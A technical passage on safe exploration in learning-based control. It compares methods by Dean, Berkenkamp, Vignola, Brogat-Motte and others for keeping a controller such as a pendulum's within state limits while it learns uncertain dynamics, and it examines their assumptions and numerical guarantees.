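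For the pendulum, suppose the designer knows that gravity acts through sin φ but not how strongly. The controller can estimate the strength by regressing the unexplained change in speed on sin φ. If 100 recorded steps cover all angles evenly, the standard error is 0.014 radians per second, and the 95 per cent interval is ±0.028, compared with the fixed bound of 0.735.

The controller can then predict the effect of gravity instead of assuming the worst. At 4 radians per second with zero mean torque and the disturbance from the 2022 simulation, the permitted spreads are:

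| Position of the rod | σ with the fixed bound | σ with estimated gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal, rising | 2.2 | 6.5 |
| Upright | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Horizontal, falling | 2.2 | 2.1 |

The estimate helps most where gravity slows the rod. It does not help where gravity pushes the rod most strongly towards the limit, because the worst case is then the actual case.

### Robust control with estimated matrices

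*Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Sarah Dean, Stephen Tu and colleagues, 2019) treats the case in which A and B are both uncertain. The true system must be exactly linear, and the designer must have estimates of the two matrices, a limit on the error in each, and a limit on the size of the disturbance. The controller applies linear feedback plus a random excitation of limited size. The designer chooses the feedback so that the state and input constraints hold for every pair of matrices within the error limits and every permitted disturbance. The allowance for model error grows with the state and the input, as in the rule for gain error.

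After the experiment, least squares gives new estimates. Their error bound is proportional to the size of the disturbance divided by the size of the excitation, and it shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of steps. This matches the scalar formula except for an additional factor that grows with the number of states and inputs. During the first experiment, the constraints are certain to hold if the initial error bounds are correct. Once the designer relies on the new bounds, the constraints hold only with high probability.

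For identifying a linear system, bounded inputs can be both safer and more informative than Gaussian ones. In the two-state example at (5, 5) with a mean input of zero, the rule permits a normal distribution with σ = 3.62. If the controller instead chose between 8.1 and −8.1 by a coin toss, x₁ would never leave its limits. The standard deviation of the input would be 8.1, so each step would provide five times as much information about the gain. A uniform draw between the same two values would also keep x₁ within its limits and would provide 1.7 times as much information as the normal distribution. However, two extreme inputs cannot show whether the response is curved, and the policy update in the 2020 paper assumes normal draws.

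### Adding the chance of a wrong bound

A bound computed from data usually holds with some probability 1 − β, because an unlucky run of disturbances can distort the estimate. The chance that the bound fails adds at most β to the risk of a violation at each step. The exploratory draw is independent of the data used to compute the bound, so if the spread rule limits the risk to r when the bound is correct, the designer must keep r + β within the permitted risk.

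The 95 per cent intervals above would alone use up a permitted risk of 0.05. With β = 0.01, the pendulum's controller must be designed for a probability of 0.96 instead of 0.95. The quantile factor rises from 2.24 to 2.32, and the permitted spread at rest falls from 14.2 to 13.7 newton-metres, before counting any gain from the better estimate. With β = 0.04, the spread would fall to 11.3. A small β is better because the interval widens slowly as β shrinks. For the strength of gravity, it grows from ±0.028 at β = 0.05 to ±0.036 at β = 0.01.

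The controller recomputes the bound as data arrive, and each new bound could be wrong. If each of 100 bounds fails with probability 0.01, the probability that at least one fails can be anywhere from 0.01 to 1. A guarantee for the whole episode therefore needs an interval that holds at all steps together with probability 1 − β. The designer then subtracts β from the permitted risk only once. For 100 steps, two constraints and a permitted risk of 0.05 for the episode, setting β = 0.01 raises the quantile factor only from 3.48 to 3.54.

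### Gaussian processes and the kernel norm

A linear model has a fixed number of unknown entries, but the model error may be any function of the state and input. In that case, measuring the error at one point z, meaning a state paired with an input, helps estimate it at other points only if the designer assumes some smoothness. A Gaussian process expresses that assumption through a kernel k(z, z′), which specifies how closely the errors at z and z′ vary together. From recorded steps, the process predicts the error at every point and gives a standard deviation s(z), which is small near the recorded points and large far from them.

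Felix Berkenkamp, Matteo Turchetta and colleagues used such intervals in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017). They assume a rough model, limits on how quickly the functions involved can change, and an initial policy that stabilizes the system in a small region. They also need a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases as the system settles. A region counts as safe if this quantity decreases at every point in it for all dynamics within the confidence interval. As data narrow the interval, the safe region can grow. With probability 1 − β, the system never leaves it. Berkenkamp and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated inverted pendulum.

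The interval in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* has a form that is now common. For a system with n state variables, the dynamics differ from the prediction at z by at most

(B + √(ln det(I + K/σ_w²) + 2 ln(n/β))) × s(z)

where K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of recorded points. B is a known limit on the kernel norm of each component of the dynamics, a measure of both the size of a function and how abruptly it changes. The interval holds with probability 1 − β at all points and after all updates together. The disturbance need only be sub-Gaussian, with σ_w as its stated standard deviation.

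For the scalar system, these advantages come with a wider interval. If the unknown function is bu, the simplest kernel is the product of the two inputs, and the norm is |b|. With B = 1, β = 0.05, σ_w = 0.1, σ = 1 and N = 100, the determinant is about 10,000, the term in brackets is 4.9 and s is 0.01 per unit of input, so the interval for b is ±0.049. The ordinary interval was ±0.02, but it holds only for a number of steps fixed in advance. If the designer knows only that |b| is at most 10, the interval widens to ±0.14.

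### Exploring in a single run without resets

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* uses this interval to plan whole trajectories. The designer must know the norm limit, the largest possible disturbance, and an initial safe set where a known policy can keep the system for every plausible model. Each plan must satisfy the state and input limits under every model in the interval and end in the safe set. Under at least one of these models, it must also pass through a point where the interval is still wide.

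Because the dynamics are uncertain, the system may never reach that point, but it still collects useful data. If the model were accurate at every step, the actual path could drift only a limited distance from the planned one. A larger drift means that the model was inaccurate somewhere on the path, and the measurement taken there corrects it. If the drift is small, the system passes close to the intended point. The interval shrinks in both cases, so exploration ends after a finite number of plans. With probability 1 − β, the limits hold at every step of the run, which is much stronger than the per-step guarantee of Okawa and colleagues.

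The main algorithm, SageDynX, explores only where better knowledge could raise the reward. It does not have to return to the safe set between plans, as long as it always has a safe way back. In simulations of a drone with six state variables and a car with four, its cumulative shortfall against a controller with perfect knowledge was about a tenth that of two alternatives, one that never learned and one that explored for a fixed period before pursuing the reward. No violations were observed for the drone or the car across ten random seeds. Computing one sequence of controls for the car took about 32 milliseconds, roughly half a time step.

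These experiments do not test the safety theorem. The software checks each plan against a finite sample of models, 15 for the drone and the car and 50 for a pendulum. The theory requires tighter constraints to cover the models missing from the sample. The experimenters omitted this tightening and instead adjusted the number of samples until it seemed sufficient. The designer had also reduced the unknown dynamics to 21 basis functions for the drone and nine for the car.

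The guarantee of near-optimal performance is weaker than it sounds because it compares the final policy only with the best one that keeps a distance ε from every limit. ε cannot be arbitrarily small, since the effect of a disturbance can grow at each step of a plan. In the pendulum experiment, the disturbance is at most 0.001 and a plan covers 31 steps. With the experiment's open-loop plans, the proof's formula gives an ε of at least 0.47, compared with a speed limit of 2.5 radians per second. The final policy may also fall short of the comparison policy by more than ten times ε. A distance measure suited to the pendulum would reduce these figures, but they show how quickly the bound loosens as plans get longer.

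### Testing a policy on sampled models

Checking a policy against every model in an interval is usually intractable. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw M complete models from a Gaussian process and require the policy to be safe in all of them. If M is large enough, at least one of these models is probably within a small distance ζ of the true dynamics at every point. A policy that is safe in that model by a sufficient margin is also safe on the real system.

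With probability at least 1 − 2β, every policy the algorithm runs keeps the expected total cost of an episode below a threshold, which is also how constrained policy optimization defines safety. The cost of a single episode may still exceed the threshold. The guarantee assumes a rough model, a limit B on the kernel norm of the model's error, and normally distributed disturbances of known size. It also assumes that at least one policy meets the safety limit by some margin for all dynamics the norm limit allows.

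The required number of samples is

M ≥ ln β / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ(ζ))))

where n is the number of state variables and φ(ζ) grows as ζ shrinks. For two state variables and β = 0.05, even ignoring φ, this gives 7 samples for B = 1, more than 160 for B = 2 and more than 24,000 for B = 3. The safety margin also grows with the square of the episode's length. With 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step and σ_w = 0.1, keeping the margin below 1 requires ζ to be about 0.000007. Almost no random model would come that close to the true one.

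Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples can be large but report that far fewer work in practice. They used 30 samples in simulations of swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, with five random seeds for each task. The algorithm met the cost limit in every training episode, while a version that checked only the average model violated it on both tasks. The theorem does not cover these main experiments, because they drew a new random prediction at every time step instead of keeping each sampled model fixed. The version analysed in the theory also had no violations in a separate comparison.

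A second comparison used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target behind tyres. Vignola and colleagues first recorded 25,000 steps under a safe but mediocre policy and trained five neural networks on them. During the online episodes, the car improved on the original policy and stayed within its limit on collision energy, which allowed light contact with the tyres. A version that used only the networks' average estimate of the cost had higher collision costs. The result covers three seeds, and there is no guarantee that any of the networks is close to the truth, but it suggests that disagreement between a few models can indicate danger on real equipment.

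Their algorithm chooses a policy that pursues the reward but also passes through enough uncertain states and inputs to yield a set amount of expected information. If the most rewarding policy already does so, no further exploration is necessary. If no safe policy can yield that amount, the algorithm stops exploring. Gaussian exploration, by contrast, varies the input just as widely in states where the model's uncertainty is already low.

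### Learning which controls are safe

In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) estimate the probability of a violation directly. They describe each control rule by a few parameters and run it several times from the same starting distribution. From these runs, they estimate the probability that the system is in the safe region at each time and the probability that it is in a region from which it can restart. They use kernel regression to extend both estimates to untried rules. A new rule is eligible if the lower confidence bounds on both probabilities are above the required levels, and they try the eligible rule they know least about.

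Brogat-Motte and colleagues need no model of the dynamics and can begin with one safe control that has a known way to restart. They assume that the distribution of the state varies smoothly with time and with the parameters of the control, and use this assumption in place of an error bound. Calculating the width of the intervals also requires upper limits on the kernel norms of the safety and restart probabilities. If these limits are unknown, they recommend overestimating them, which preserves safety but slows exploration. They leave estimating the limits from data to future work.

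Their theorem guarantees that every control the method tries or finally certifies meets the required probabilities. As in the Fujitsu papers, the safety probability applies to each moment separately, not to a whole run.

For four state variables, two control parameters, 1,000 controls and the smoothness that ensures fast convergence, the theorem's condition requires the method to run each control roughly 250,000 times, up to an unknown constant. That many runs are possible in a simulator but not on most physical machines.

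They tested the method on a simulated vehicle that moves in a plane with a patch of strong random disturbance. After 1,000 controls, they compared predicted and actual safety probabilities for controls across the whole range. With a permitted violation probability of 0.1, the mean squared error was 0.70, so predictions were typically wrong by more than 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without a safety requirement, the error was 0.002. The difference shows how little of the range the strict limit allowed the method to explore. The large error is probably harmless, because the regression predicts a safety probability near zero for controls unlike any already tried, so the method never selects them.

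### Whether the new assumptions are easier to know

| Method | What the designer supplies instead of δ_j | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Dean and colleagues | An exactly linear system, limits on the initial matrix errors, the largest disturbance | All constraints, at first with certainty |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | A valid confidence interval, limits on rates of change, an initial stabilizing policy | Never leaving the safe region |
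| *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* | A kernel norm, the largest disturbance, an initial safe set | All limits at every step of the run |
| Vignola and colleagues | A rough model, a kernel norm, normal disturbances, an initial safe policy | The expected total cost of every episode |
| Brogat-Motte and colleagues | Smoothness, two kernel norms, one safe control and a way to restart | The probability of being safe at each moment |

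A kernel norm is harder to know than a fixed error bound. If the model error has norm at most B, its size at z is at most B√k(z, z), so knowing B already gives a fixed bound. The norm also limits how abruptly the error can change, which lets the designer tighten the bound as exploration adds data.

The additional assumption can fail when the pivot has dry friction. Suppose friction slows the rod by 0.05 radians per second at each step, whichever way it turns. The error of a model without friction is then −0.05 at a speed of 0.05 and +0.05 at a speed of −0.05. The squared exponential kernel, a common choice, sets the correlation between values at two points a distance r apart to exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where the designer chooses the length ℓ. With ℓ = 1 radian per second, any function that takes these two error values has a norm of at least 1.0. If the same two values occurred at speeds far apart, the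 minimum norm would be only 0.07.

A designer who thinks mainly about the size of the error might choose a norm bound of B = 0.1. After an exact measurement at a speed of 0.05, the Gaussian process predicts an error of −0.05 ± 0.01 at a speed of −0.05, but the true error there is +0.05. A fixed bound of 0.05 on the size of the error would have been correct at both speeds. The recorded values imply a minimum norm, so they can show that B is too small, but they can't confirm that it is large enough because the function may change abruptly between the recorded points.

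Underestimating the disturbance is also harmful. If we assume σ_w is 0.1 in the scalar example but it is really 0.2, the 95 per cent interval for the gain misses the true value about a third of the time. More data make the misses smaller but not less frequent, because the interval and the actual error shrink at the same rate.

An initial safe policy is easier to find, since most equipment already runs under some controller. Brogat-Motte and colleagues need a single safe control, and 29 independent runs of it without a violation would give 95 per cent confidence that a run is safe with probability at least 0.9. Such runs are not enough for Vignola and colleagues, because their initial policy must be safe under every model the norm limit allows, and past runs show only that it was safe on the real system.

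A reasonable compromise for the spread rule is to estimate a few physical quantities, such as the input gain and the strength of gravity, and keep a small fixed bound for everything else. If the designer reserves 0.05 radians per second per step for friction and other omitted effects, the permitted spread with the rod upright at 4 radians per second falls from 4.4 to 4.3 newton-metres, still nearly twice the 2.2 that the original bound allows. The omitted effects can also distort the estimated strength of gravity, by up to 0.064 if the recorded angles are evenly distributed. The controller must multiply this distortion by |sin φ| and add the result to the interval.
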